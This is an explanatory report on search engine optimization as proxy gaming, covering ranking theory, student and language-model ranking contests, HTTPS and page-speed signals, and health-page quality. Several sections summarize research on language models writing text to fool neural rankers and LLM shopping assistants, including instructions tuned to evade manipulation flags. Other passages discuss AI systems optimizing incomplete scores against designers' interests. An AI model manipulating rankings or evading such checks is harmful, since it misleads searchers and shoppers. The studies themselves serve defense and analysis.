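Without paid links, moderately effective SEO generally improves the ranking when quality and earnings per visitor are perfectly correlated, and harms it when they are perfectly opposed. Between these extremes, some level of SEO can help if the correlation is positive enough.

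When sites can also buy ads, more effective SEO makes a good top result more likely whatever the correlation, as long as searchers can check another link with little effort and every site can afford the minimum price of an ad. A good site that loses the unpaid link can buy an ad, and searchers who land on a poor site will move on to the good one. The poor site therefore gains nothing from the top link, while the good site still wants that link because it saves paying for an ad. If low-earning sites can't afford ads, the correlation again has to be high enough for SEO to help. Whenever SEO improves the unpaid result in this way, the engine's revenue falls because searchers click on fewer ads.

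The argument about ads depends on visitors recognizing poor quality as soon as they arrive. That is plausible for a page of repeated keywords but less so for a fluent article with errors.

### How a good ranking can discourage useful pages

Under standard assumptions, the best way to rank a fixed collection of pages for searchers is by their probability of relevance, which is called the probability ranking principle. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) showed that this ranking can be suboptimal when page authors choose what to write in response to it, even if none of them cheats.

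In one of their examples, two thirds of queries concern one topic and one third concern another. Two publishers each write one page. If both choose the popular topic, each comes first for half of that topic's queries, or a third of the total. Neither gains by switching, since the other topic would also bring in a third. A third of searchers find nothing, although one page on each topic would have served every searcher. If each page covers a single topic and both publishers write equally well, no other ranking rule can guarantee a better result across all mixes of queries.

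Now suppose a publisher can cover both topics on one page, which serves readers 90 percent as well as a dedicated page. If the engine always puts the dedicated page first, both publishers may still stick to the popular topic, and searchers get 67 percent of the possible benefit. The engine could instead put a two-topic page ahead of a dedicated one for about 29 percent of queries on the popular topic. Covering both topics then pays, and even the worst stable outcome gives searchers about 91 percent. For two publishers and two topics, Ben Basat and colleagues proved that such a randomized rule does better under these conditions:

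- A two-topic page is worth a fraction c of a dedicated page, and c is more than one half.
- The popular topic's share of queries is at least two thirds but less than 2c/(c + 1).

The principle can also fail when publishers differ in ability. A publisher who is good at two topics may choose the one where a rival is almost as good, and leave the other uncovered. In the worst case, searchers get only about half the possible benefit. With two publishers, ordering pages of similar quality by a coin flip raises this worst case to about 59 percent, because the stronger publisher can no longer count on beating the rival.

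These examples leave out spam, because they assume that searchers read only the top result and that publishers earn exactly what readers gain. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) argues that authors' incentives matter well beyond the need to fight spam. The result also exposes a gap in how Google checks its changes, because raters compare the old and new rankings using existing pages and can't judge the pages that authors will write or drop in response. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) proved that these responses may not settle into a stable outcome when authors compete over several queries at once.

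### Incomplete scores and repeated revision

A ranking score never includes everything of value, and neither does a reward model in AI training. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed what happens when an AI system keeps optimizing an incomplete score. Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, but the score counts only the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

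Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two values at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts toward revenue and engagement, the two values it is scored on, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four equal 5. Its score is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

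The damage stops there because pushing the other two values below zero would free no more attention. Losses can be far larger where lowering an omitted attribute always frees something for the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimization drives the true benefit below any given level, whichever attributes the score includes, under these assumptions:

- The score omits at least one valued attribute and never changes.
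- The attributes compete for limited resources, and lowering any one of them always frees some for the others.
- The system keeps going until its score is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or harmful overall. Diminishing returns typically have this effect.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

They then let the designer replace the score at regular intervals. The designer always scores the attributes that currently yield the most benefit per unit of resource. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at first, because they are scarce. Their advantage disappears when all four values reach 5, and the designer stops the system there, at the best possible total. The original score was right at the start and became harmful only because it had worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that each round of revision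 yields a gain under different assumptions:

- The system wastes nothing, so it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as this helps its score.
- The designer knows which attributes matter most at the moment and can score them.
- The system changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions.
- The system does not interfere with the revisions.
- Benefits and resource limits change smoothly, without increasing returns.

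The guarantee holds only while the attributes in the score matter more than the most important attribute outside it. Without the assumption about waste, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

In this model, correcting a proxy quickly is only one of several conditions for keeping it on target. A designer who revises quickly can still do harm by misjudging what the score now neglects. The first premise of the reassuring argument about AI, that a proxy fails only if optimization outruns correction, is therefore too simple.

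A score can also fail by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system whose score wrongly gives an intermediate step one twentieth of the reward for the real goal. After reaching the real goal, the system would earn nothing for a long time, so it scores best by staying at the intermediate step.

### Which assumptions hold in search

Search meets some of these assumptions fairly well. Most site owners are too small to influence Google's rules, so they take the rules as given and respond, as in strategic classification. Google can also estimate many of their costs, because sellers of links and cheap articles charge market prices. A spammer has no direct way to stop Google from changing its signals.

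Other assumptions of strategic classification don't hold for search. Google doesn't publish its full rule, and it learns which pages deserve to rank from raters who make mistakes. The model assumes that other people's actions don't affect how hard it is to raise a score, but spammers with link farms can cooperate to raise each other's scores. It also accepts everyone who passes the cutoff, whereas a results page has about ten places. One owner's faking therefore raises the score that everyone else needs, and the burden on honest sites can keep growing.

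Search also fails to meet two of the conditions under which revision is sure to help. Spammers are wasteful. They kept posting blog comments that took up bloggers' time but did little or nothing to raise the spammers' rankings. Revision can also be slow. Google released Panda about three years after content farms became a problem for it.

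## Controlled experiments on ranking models and AI answer engines

The theorems about gaming assume that people respond to a scoring rule in their own best interest. In a controlled experiment, researchers can observe how people actually respond, and can swap one ranker for another while keeping everything else the same. This lets them test whether a ranker that learns from examples is harder to game than a hand-written formula.

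A trained model can match a page to a query by meaning, so repeating a keyword may do little to raise the page's rank. But nobody chose the model's internal rules one by one, so it may also rank pages higher for features unrelated to relevance, and its designers may not know which ones.

### Students who rewrote texts to win a query

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran a ranking competition among 52 students on a university course. The competition used 31 queries, most with commercial intent, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student competed on three queries, usually against four others, over eight rounds. Students received an example of a relevant text and wrote their own of up to 150 words. After each round they saw how the ranker had ordered the competing texts, and high places earned extra credit for the exam.

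The ranker combined 25 features of a text in a large set of decision trees. The researchers had trained it on web pages and did not retrain it during the contest. The students did not know which features it used. To discourage keyword stuffing, the researchers had five crowd workers check every text. A text risked losing a place if at least four of them judged it stuffed.

The students kept overtaking one another. Only two never won a round, nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24, and most winners held first place for at most three rounds in a row. Winners tended to leave their texts alone, while losers made theirs more like the winner's. This also brought the losers' texts closer to the winner's on features the students had never heard of, such as the ratio of common function words to other words. Raifer and colleagues then trained a classifier, without access to the ranker, on how each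 losing text had changed and how closely it resembled the previous winner. When one of the losers won the next round, the classifier identified it about 75 percent of the time, against 24 percent for a random guess.

Copying the winner makes sense for an author who knows nothing about the ranker. Suppose the ranker prefers a certain share of query words in a text, and the score falls on either side of that share. If the winner's share is 5 percent and the loser's is 2 percent, the ideal cannot be below 2 percent, because the loser would then have won. Using fewer query words can only hurt the loser, while moving toward 5 percent may help. Raifer and colleagues proved that, for such rankers, an author who moves toward the winner minimizes the worst-case regret, provided the others do the same. The ranker in the contest was more complicated, but the students behaved much as if it were this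 simple.

The share of texts that crowd workers judged relevant fell over the eight rounds, and so did the quality of the ranking. Raifer and colleagues took this as evidence that search engine optimization does harm, but their own rules probably caused part of the decline. In the first two rounds most students had barely changed the example text, so from the second round the researchers based half the score on how much a text differed from the example. This was a proxy for original writing, and students gamed it almost at once by adding noise and irrelevant material. The contest is therefore good evidence that authors copy winners, but weak evidence that competition alone makes texts less relevant.

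Keyword stuffing mostly declined until the fifth round, when the researchers raised the reward for first place and stopped rewarding the lowest places. It then increased again. Raifer and colleagues suggest that the larger reward made students more willing to manipulate their texts, but one contest with one rule change cannot establish this.

### Contests between language models

Later contests varied the authors and the ranker. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) had people compete for several queries on the same topic at once, with neural and non-neural rankers. The competitors still borrowed from highly ranked texts, though somewhat less when they used AI writing tools.

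In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with small language models, which competed for 30 queries over 30 rounds. The models copied more than students did in a seven-round contest that used the same neural ranker. When five copies of Google's Gemma model competed, they ended up with about 2.5 different texts between them.

Three crowd workers also judged whether each top-ranked text was valid, keyword-stuffed or spam. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three judged the language models' texts valid, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students' texts. But the models' texts were slightly less relevant to the query. The language models' texts would have scored higher on a check for spam alone, although they served the searcher no better.

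The same experiments provide the most direct comparison of learned and hand-built rankers. Mordo and colleagues held the language model constant and compared two neural rankers, E5 and Contriever, with BM25, a standard hand-built formula based on word counts. The amount of copying was similar under all three. Crowd workers judged the winning texts under E5 and BM25 to be about equally relevant and equally free of spam. The choice of language model and the wording of its instructions made far more difference than the ranker did.

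This is evidence against the idea that neural rankers automatically push authors toward better writing. It is limited evidence about resistance to attack, because the language models were optimizing under instructions to stay close to the original text, and a spammer would ignore that restriction.

In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to win ranking competitions. They collected pairs of rewritten texts, one that had ranked high and one that had ranked low, and trained the model to produce text more like the high-ranking one. Against four untrained competitors built on various models, the trained model won 60 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A version trained on the ranker's preferences alone, without practice against competitors, won 29 percent.

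They also tested what happened when the ranker changed, which is roughly what a site owner faces after a ranking update. The results depended heavily on the ranker used in training:

| Ranker in training | Ranker in the contest | Rounds won by the trained author |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | E5 | 60% |
| E5 | Contriever | 28% |
| E5 | BM25 | 29% |
| Contriever | E5 | 50% |
| Contriever | BM25 | 58% |

An author trained on E5 lost most of its advantage under another ranker, but one trained on Contriever did well even under BM25, which works quite differently. Changing a search engine's ranker therefore may not undo what optimizers have learned. Some of what they learned may be harmless, since the trained author's texts were also significantly more relevant than its rivals' in the first round.

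### Attacks on neural ranking models

In these competitions, authors rewrote texts that were already about the query. Studies of attacks use a harsher test. They take a document that the ranker has placed low and change it slightly without making it more useful. If the document then rises, the ranker has rewarded something other than relevance.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, developed an attack called CRAFT, in which a language model writes text to insert into an otherwise unchanged document. They tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages that researchers often use to compare rankers, and on two sets of 200 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. For each query, a conventional word-matching method retrieved 1,000 passages and a neural ranker ordered them. The researchers then chose five passages from places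 51 to 100 and the five ranked last.

The table shows how far the passages rose when the language model could see the ranker's response and revise its sentence up to five times. Each row covers 5,000 passages across 1,000 queries.

| Original place | Reached the top 10 | Reached the top 50 | Average places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 100 | 62% | 93% | 59 |
| 996 to 1,000 | 29% | 49% | 781 |

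These are best-case figures, because the researchers kept the most successful of several versions of each passage. They used the strongest examples to train other language models, which could then write a sentence in one attempt without consulting the ranker. In the second row, one added sentence moved almost a third of the worst-placed passages to the first page of results.

The changes were also hard to detect. A standard automatic test of whether text is well formed scored the altered passages almost the same as the originals. In the higher-placed group, the altered passages scored 0.77 and the originals 0.78. In the lowest-placed group, both scored 0.72. Earlier tricks, such as hidden keywords and lists of repeated terms, were easy to filter once engineers knew to look for them.

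Bigdeli and colleagues found that the attack also worked on rankers it had not been trained on. These included other models that process the query and passage together, a model that turns each into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and RankZephyr, a language model that sorts a list of passages directly. This matters because a spammer cannot practice freely on a live search engine. It also suggests that the weakness comes partly from something these rankers share, so replacing one with another may not remove it.

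Google is harder to attack than a text ranker because its score also depends on links, clicks and the quality of the site. A new site with one well-chosen sentence would do badly on all three. Its owner would also have to wait for Google to index each change, would see only the resulting rank, and could lose the site's traffic to a manual action. These obstacles may make an attack unprofitable on the web even if it costs almost nothing in a laboratory.

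In other cases, laboratory experiments may understate the danger. A spammer who rents space on a respected site already has good scores on the other signals, so the text may decide the ranking. The researchers also tested text changes alone, but a real spammer can combine them with bought links and fake clicks. Because the ranker never changed during the attack, the results measure how much an attacker can gain before the first repair, not how long the gain would last.

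### A defense with a guarantee

Engineers usually defend a ranker against attacks they have already seen, for example by training it on manipulated texts. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that such defenses tend to be narrow. One that works against deliberate misspellings often fails when an attacker substitutes whole words. The researchers wanted a mathematical guarantee that would hold against unforeseen attacks.

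The guarantee covers the top K places, for example the top ten. The ranking is certified if an attacker cannot move any document ranked below K into the top K by replacing up to R of its words.

To protect a neural ranker against small changes to a text, RobustMask hides a random selection of the text's words and has the ranker compare what is left with a competing text. It repeats this many times with different words hidden and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has changed 5 words of a 100-word text and each copy leaves 10 random words visible, about 58 percent of the copies will show none of the changed words, so the attack cannot affect a majority of the votes. Hiding more words protects against larger changes but leaves the ranker less to judge by.

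Liu and colleagues could certify more than 20 percent of candidate documents within the top ten places against changes to as much as 30 percent of their words. The remaining candidates had no guarantee at that level, although an actual attack might still have failed. The defense cut the success rate of one well-known attack, which replaces words with synonyms, from 57.4 percent to 16.7 percent. Without an attack, it made the ranking on MS MARCO 1 to 2 percent worse by standard measures, compared with about 3 to 5 percent for an earlier certified method.

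That is a modest sacrifice, but the guarantee is narrow. It covers replacing words in a text of fixed length, not inserting a new sentence as CRAFT does, and it does not cover links or clicks. It also protects the ranker's original order, including its mistakes.

The guarantee's definition also has a less obvious drawback. It covers every possible replacement of up to R words, including those that would improve the page. Where the guarantee holds, an honest owner who rewrites 30 percent of a page to answer the query properly can't reach the top ten either. Measuring the ranking on unaltered documents doesn't reveal this loss, because it affects pages that their owners haven't yet improved.

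### Why Google builds signals that engineers can repair

So far, neural rankers have not proved much harder to game than simple formulas. A search engine also needs to be repairable, because when an attack succeeds, engineers have to find the cause and correct it without damaging other results. A signal can be easy to exploit but also easy to repair. With word counts, for example, an engineer can see that a page ranked highly because it repeated a term, and can limit how much repetition counts.

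Google builds most signals by hand so that they are easier to fix, Hyung-Jin Kim explained in the call whose notes the US Department of Justice published. The exceptions he named were RankBrain and DeepRank, which rely on language models. He said Microsoft used machine learning to build very complex systems. When something went wrong in such a system, engineers had trouble finding and fixing the cause, and he said deep learning had made the problem worse. Kim considered the ease of fixing Google's signals a big advantage over Microsoft's Bing. His colleagues could adjust how a signal handled unusual cases, for example after criticism in the press.

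Google has also tried to make its neural models easier to inspect. Kim described a system called eDeepRank, which is meant to break signals based on language models into components that engineers can understand, but he said he did not know its details well.

Kim was describing a rival's system from the outside, and the notes contain no figures on how long either company takes to repair a fault. His argument is still plausible. Engineers can retrain a neural ranker on examples of a new attack, but as Liu and colleagues observed, the retrained ranker may be protected only against that kind of attack. Engineers who know why a signal failed are more likely to fix the whole class of failures.

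Building signals by hand also takes a lot of work. Kim said that Google's measure of topicality was constantly being developed from its beginning until about 2020, and has changed less since. Engineers could have solved most of its problems by then, or moved on to other problems, such as page quality. Either way, they could repair the signal, but it needed more than a few repairs.

### Optimizing for answer engines

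An answer engine retrieves pages and has a language model write an answer from them. Changing a page to get the model to cite or recommend the site is called generative engine optimization (GEO). Aggarwal and colleagues introduced GEO in a 2024 study. According to *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), the study showed that adding statistics, quotations and citations could make a page substantially more visible in generated answers.

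Their measure of visibility combined word count, citation position and a language model's assessment of quality. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) objected in *E-GEO* that such a score does not translate directly into anything a business cares about. They instead studied online shopping, where an assistant often ranks products and a higher rank tends to bring more sales.

The researchers took 13,746 requests for advice from a Reddit forum about durable products, had a language model reword them as questions to a shopping assistant, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. Five language models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as the shopping assistant. For each of 2,000 test requests, the researchers had another language model rewrite one listing and measured how many places the listing moved in the ranking. They did not give the rewriting model the request.

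Simple methods had mixed results. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to improve a listing's rank, the listing rose 0.56 places on average, but with the older GPT-4o-mini, listings fell 0.36 places. Common advice was often harmful. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, 11 of 15 standard instructions did worse than a plain request to rank higher, and writing in the style of an advertisement lowered a listing by 1.2 to 2.3 places.

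Bagga and colleagues then had a language model revise the 15 instructions repeatedly in response to the results. The revisions improved the outcome in 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and assistant, although none of the optimized instructions gained more than 0.7 places on average. The instructions started out very different but ended up as similar requests for text that matched what buyers were likely to want, used relevant keywords, was easy to scan and stuck to the facts.

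To see whether manipulation would work better, the researchers included a clause telling the assistant to rank misleading or manipulative descriptions lower and to list the products concerned. They tried 14 kinds of manipulation, such as fake reviews and hidden commands. The more often an assistant flagged a kind of manipulation, the lower the listings that used it tended to rank. GPT-5 and Claude caught most of the attacks, while the other three assistants were easier to fool.

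Bagga and colleagues next optimized four instructions to produce listings that gained rank without being flagged. Across the 20 combinations of instruction and assistant, the flag rate fell by an average of 60 percentage points and the listings gained 2.2 places compared with the original instructions. One instruction originally asked for extreme superlatives, and its optimized version asked for careful, factual prose. The assistants flagged every listing produced by the original version but fewer than 8 percent of those produced by the optimized one. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the original version's listings lost an average of 4.14 places, while the optimized version's gained 0.52. They concluded that, with the clause in place, rank gains came from better content instead of manipulation.

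The experiment supports part of that conclusion. Crude manipulation failed, and the search for a more effective approach led toward a sober style. But the same language model both ranked the products and decided which descriptions were questionable, so a false claim it missed in neutral prose would have counted as a success for good content. Three volunteers compared 100 rewritten listings with the originals and gave them an average of 91 out of 100 for accuracy, although those listings came from the ordinary optimization, not the version that tried to escape detection.

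Attackers may also have better methods than the ones Bagga and colleagues tried. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested text that a small open model had written to promote home and kitchen products. When the researchers gave this text to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, added text in the style of reasoning or product reviews promoted products more successfully than several earlier attacks. It worked on all four models, and the attackers did not need access to any of them.

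Google's spam rules now forbid attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but they don't show how often those attempts succeed. Bagga and colleagues included every product among the ten candidates, whereas a shopping assistant on the web must first retrieve a product. Such an assistant also uses prices, stock levels and sponsored placements.

### What happens when everyone optimizes

Bagga and colleagues changed one listing at a time. If all ten sellers rewrite their listings, their average gain in rank must be zero, because every place one product gains, another loses. Shoppers could still benefit if the descriptions became more informative, but they would lose if every seller learned to write what the assistant ranks highly and its rankings became a poorer guide to the products.

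Gao and colleagues simulated this situation with a ranker that never changed. They used queries and documents from C-SEO Bench, a test collection that Puerto and colleagues released in 2025, covering retail, video games, books, web questions, news and debate. In each of 20 rounds, a language model ranked the documents for each query, and a simple statistical model identified the five features that best distinguished the top tenth from the rest. A second language model then rewrote about 29 percent of the rest, chosen at random, to be more like the top tenth. A third language model, from a different company, judged the quality of the documents.

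The ranking was a reasonable proxy for visibility. When the ranker wrote answers with citations, a cited document had ranked above an uncited one about 85 percent of the time.

Gao and colleagues found that the correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the winners' features was weak from the start, at no more than about 0.2. It fell in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.068, which made copying the winners an even poorer guide to writing a good document. In three areas, they also ran a version in which the documents moved toward randomly chosen features, to check whether rewriting alone caused the decline.

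| Subject | Change when documents copied winners | Change with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The comparison suggests that trying to rank higher caused most of the damage. This is less clear for debate, where the correlation with random features started at only 0.009, so it could not fall much before reaching zero.

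The documents mostly did not get worse, and in retail they improved. This differs from the usual picture of spam, in which bad pages drive out good ones. In the simulation, the documents stayed about as good as before, but the features that raised their rank became a poorer guide to quality for authors and engineers. A search engine that checked only the average quality of its results could miss this change.

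## Before-and-after evidence: what sites did when Google announced what it rewards

In Gao and colleagues' simulation, documents took on whatever features the top-ranked ones shared. A search engine can try to steer what site owners copy by announcing a reward for a feature that helps searchers and is hard to fake. The aim is to make owners put in the kind of useful effort that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied.

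Google told sites it would reward encrypted connections in 2014, mobile-friendly pages in 2015, and page speed and stability in 2021. These announcements are natural experiments, meaning that researchers can compare behavior before and after them even though nobody arranged them for research. The experiments are weak because Google announced each signal to every site at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

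### What Google publishes

In October 2022 Google replaced its Webmaster Guidelines with Search Essentials, which has three parts. The technical requirements are minimal, and most sites meet them without trying. The spam policies describe techniques that can get a page demoted or removed. The best practices include using the words that searchers would use and putting them in the title and main heading. Early spammers did this to excess, and Google gives no number for how much is too much. Google also warns that a page may follow all the advice and still not appear in the results.

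Google publishes its instructions to human raters too. Ben Gomes, then a senior Google search executive, told CNBC that the instructions show "where we want the search algorithm to go" but not how it ranks results, according to Seobility's *How to Soar to the Top of Google's Rankings with E-E-A-T*. E-E-A-T stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google added experience in December 2022 and suggested that site owners use the four qualities to assess their own work.

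These documents mostly describe the target. Google keeps most of the proxy secret, including the weights of its signals and the details of how it detects spam. The three announced signals are exceptions, because for each one Google named a property that site owners could measure and told them it would affect their rank.

### Encrypted connections

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a site so that others on the network can't read or alter it. *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) announced that Google would favor sites that used HTTPS. The signal was "very lightweight" and affected fewer than 1 percent of queries, though Google might strengthen it later. In 2015, Google's Gary Illyes described it as a possible tiebreaker between results of equal quality (Bonderud, 2015).

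The longest series on HTTPS adoption is in *Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026). Helme repeatedly crawled a list of the million most popular sites and counted those that redirect visitors to HTTPS.

| Crawl | Sites that redirect to HTTPS |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | 62,043 |
| March 2020 | 528,498 |
| June 2022 | 589,979 |
| June 2026 | 658,038 |

The 2026 figure is 80 percent of the sites that responded. The 2015 figure, from a year after Google's announcement, is under 7 percent. Helme has no count from before the announcement, but the signal can account for at most that 7 percent in its first year.

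The share is higher among the sites that Chrome users visit. HTTP Archive, a project that loads pages from millions of these sites and records how they are built, found that 89 percent of mobile home pages used HTTPS in 2022. The latest figure, in HTTP Archive's *Security*, is 97.3 percent.

Most of this growth probably had other causes. Certificates, which a site needs for HTTPS, could cost hundreds of dollars a year. Let's Encrypt began issuing them free in late 2015 and had covered 223 million domain names by January 2019, according to *Let's Encrypt* (2019). In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people not to enter passwords on unencrypted sites.

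In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), Felt, Barnes and colleagues credited growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that had added HTTPS. They wrote that Google's ranking signal encourages adoption "in theory". Four of the six authors worked at Google, so they had little reason to play down the signal's contribution. They also cited an earlier study that found a 23 percent rise in the number of popular sites with certificates between 2012 and 2013, before Google rewarded HTTPS.

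Differences between hosting companies give a better test, because the ranking reward was the same for all their customers. In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) examined sites outside the 10,000 most popular. In August 2017, 80.6 percent of the sites on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, compared with 23.8 percent on GoDaddy. Cloudflare turned it on automatically at no charge, while GoDaddy didn't offer it with its cheapest website builder and charged for it on other plans. The two companies may attract different customers, but the gap suggests that price and convenience mattered far more than a small gain in rank.

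The HTTPS ranking signal was one part of a campaign that also made real compliance more convenient and almost free. Google sponsored Let's Encrypt and made encryption automatic on some of its own services, as *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (2017) describes.

The campaign succeeded, and with 97 percent of pages using HTTPS, the signal can hardly help a search engine choose between them. It was never a good guide to content either, since a certificate can show that an owner controls a domain but not that the owner is honest or well informed.

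### Mobile-friendly pages

The effect of Google's reward for mobile-friendly pages is harder to assess. As phones spread, sites that were unreadable on them would have lost visitors whatever Google did, so even a sharp rise in mobile-friendly pages would not show how much the reward contributed. The US Department of Justice published notes of a call with Pandu Nayak that describe the policy as a contribution to the web but give no figure for how many sites changed because of it.

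### Page speed and stability

In 2021 Google began using three measures called Core Web Vitals in ranking. To pass under the current thresholds, a site must meet each of these standards in at least 75 percent of visits:

- The largest visible item appears within 2.5 seconds.
- The page responds to a click or tap within 200 milliseconds.
- The layout barely moves while loading, with a shift score of 0.1 or less.

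The table shows the share of sites that passed all three. The 2021 figures come from Shno, which credits HTTP Archive's annual report, and the rest come from HTTP Archive's *Performance*.

| Year | On phones | On desktop computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32% | 41% |
| 2023 | 36% | 48% |
| 2024 | 44% | 55% |
| 2025 | 48% | 56% |

Uxify's *How web performance improved in Q1 2025* describes the desktop pass rate of 56.2 percent in March 2025 as a 65.8 percent improvement on May 2020, which implies a rate of roughly 34 percent before the ranking change. In January 2026, 55.7 percent of sites worldwide passed, according to Shno. The real improvement may be larger than these figures suggest. Google replaced its responsiveness test with a much harder one in 2024, so older pass rates may reflect an easier standard (Digital Applied, 2026).

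HTTP Archive attributes part of the rise to better browsers, devices and networks rather than to site owners' work, and its laboratory test supports this. The test loads pages on a simulated phone whose processing power stays the same from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the median time that a page was too busy to respond rose by 58 percent, from 1.2 to 1.9 seconds. Over the same year, the share of sites that responded quickly to real phone users rose from 74 to 77 percent. Faster phones may have made up for heavier code. Or developers may have sped up the interactions that Google measures and left other work running in the background.

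The median mobile home page grew from 845 kilobytes in 2015 to 2,362 in 2025, according to CSS-Tricks' *HTTP Archive 2025 Web Almanac*. Sites with smaller pages were still more likely to load quickly in a November 2026 sample of about 204,000 sites. *Total page weight and the Core Web Vitals* (Karel, 2026) found that 90 percent of sites with pages under 1.2 megabytes did so, compared with 75 percent of those over 5 megabytes.

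Even so, Core Web Vitals have stayed close to their narrow target. The scores come from real Chrome users' visits, so a site owner who wants to pass has to give those users a page that loads and responds quickly. The scores don't measure whether the information on the page is any good.

### Properties that owners can imitate

Expertise is easier to fake than page speed, because a reader or rater usually sees only what the page claims about its author. The rater guidelines say that good medical advice should come from people with medical expertise and be reviewed and updated regularly. *Google E-A-T and Healthcare Content*, by the marketing firm Healthcare Success, quotes this and advises clinics to make their experts' credentials easy for patients to find. This is useful advice for a clinic with real experts, but a site without any can invent an author and write a similar biography in minutes.

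Product reviews have the same weakness. Newstex's *Improve the trustworthiness of your website* suggests explaining how the reviewer tested a product or showing the raw data. But a site owner can add "tested by our experts" in a few seconds, without spending the money and days of work needed to test ten vacuum cleaners. The date at the top of a page shows readers that it is regularly updated, but an owner can change the date without changing the article.

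Advice to writers can turn these qualities into a checklist. Washington State University's *The Basics of Writing for Search Engines* describes the four E-E-A-T qualities and tells writers to "incorporate each aspect" into their copy. But experience and expertise belong to the author, so a writer who lacks them can only make the copy look as if it has them.

It isn't clear how much such additions improve a page's rank. Raters' scores don't directly change any page's rank, so a false biography would help only if some automated signal responded to it, or if readers who believed it behaved in ways that Google rewards.

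### Why "write helpful content" is not a test

A site owner can check encryption with a free online tool and compare a page's speed with published thresholds. Google's advice on helpful content offers no similar tool or threshold. SEO Insights (2026) reproduces the questions in that advice. Google calls perhaps the most important one "why", meaning why the owner created the page, and the right answer is primarily to help people.

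Almost any owner can give that answer sincerely. Someone who writes about gout because many people search for it wants both to help them and earn money from their visits, and no measurement shows which motive came first. If the site then loses half its visitors, the owner can't tell which pages failed or whether a revision has fixed them. The questions about automation, such as whether visitors can tell that software helped write a page, are easier to check. But an owner can satisfy that one by adding a notice without changing the article.

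Optimizers have responded by looking for a test of their own. Searchable's *Decoded* matches each phrase of Google's text to names from leaked documents and the antitrust trial. For example, it links "helpful, reliable information" to the quality score Q* and an attribute called siteAuthority. These matches are guesses, so a site owner who relies on them is optimizing for Searchable's theory of Google's proxy.

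Being vague about what counts as helpful benefits Google in one way, because with an exact test, such as a minimum length or number of sources, content farms would know the least they had to do. But it also hurts honest site owners, who can't find out what is wrong with their pages.

### How readers judge optimized pages

If published guidance led optimizers to improve their pages, optimized pages might be at least as good as others. Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski (2022), in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?*, tested this for health information. They collected 1,059 results from 15 Google searches for common diseases, such as asthma and cataracts. Their software looked for 21 signs of SEO, such as an optimization plugin in the page's code. It classified 337 pages as optimized, 507 as probably optimized and 200 as not optimized; the other 15 were from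 Wikipedia. About 80 percent of the results were therefore classified as optimized or probably optimized.

Fifty members of the public and 11 medical librarians then rated screenshots of pages from the optimized and non-optimized groups from 0 to 100. The librarians rated a subset of the pages the public saw.

| Quality rated | Raters | Optimized | Not optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Public | 70 | 76 |
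| Expertise | Librarians | 67 | 77 |
| Trustworthiness | Public | 71 | 76 |
| Trustworthiness | Librarians | 69 | 79 |
| Accuracy | Librarians | 69 | 71 |

Both groups saw more expertise in the pages that were not optimized, yet the optimized pages ranked higher, at an average position of 35 compared with 41. This is the opposite of what Google would want, but the evidence is thin. Of the seven qualities that both groups rated, only expertise showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.044). If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one of the seven would come out significant about 30 percent of the time. The qualities overlap, so the true chance of a false positive is probably lower.

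The librarians also saw almost no difference in accuracy, which matters more to a patient than an impression of expertise. They were trained to assess health information but were not doctors.

The result doesn't show that SEO makes pages worse. Companies such as drug makers ran 36 percent of the optimized pages but only 15 percent of the others, while clinics and doctors' offices ran 39 percent of the pages without SEO, so readers may have been reacting to who published a page. The software also counted every news site as optimized. All the pages came from roughly the first seven pages of Google's results, and a page without SEO needs other strengths to rank that high, so the two groups could differ even if SEO never changed the quality of any page.

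The readers' comments show how they formed their impressions. They praised reference lists and complained about advertisements, and a missing reference list counted against a page on several qualities. Schultheiß and colleagues note that other researchers found that references make even pseudoscientific texts seem more credible. An optimizer who read these comments could easily add references, and the next group of readers might rate the page higher for no good reason.

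Useful sites may also lack the means to follow Google's guidance. For *Becoming visible with limited resources*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski interviewed representatives of seven German non-profit online magazines. The magazines needed to be visible to pursue goals such as public education, but had few resources for SEO. Acting on the guidance takes staff time, which a drug company can spare more easily.

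### When publishing a signal helps

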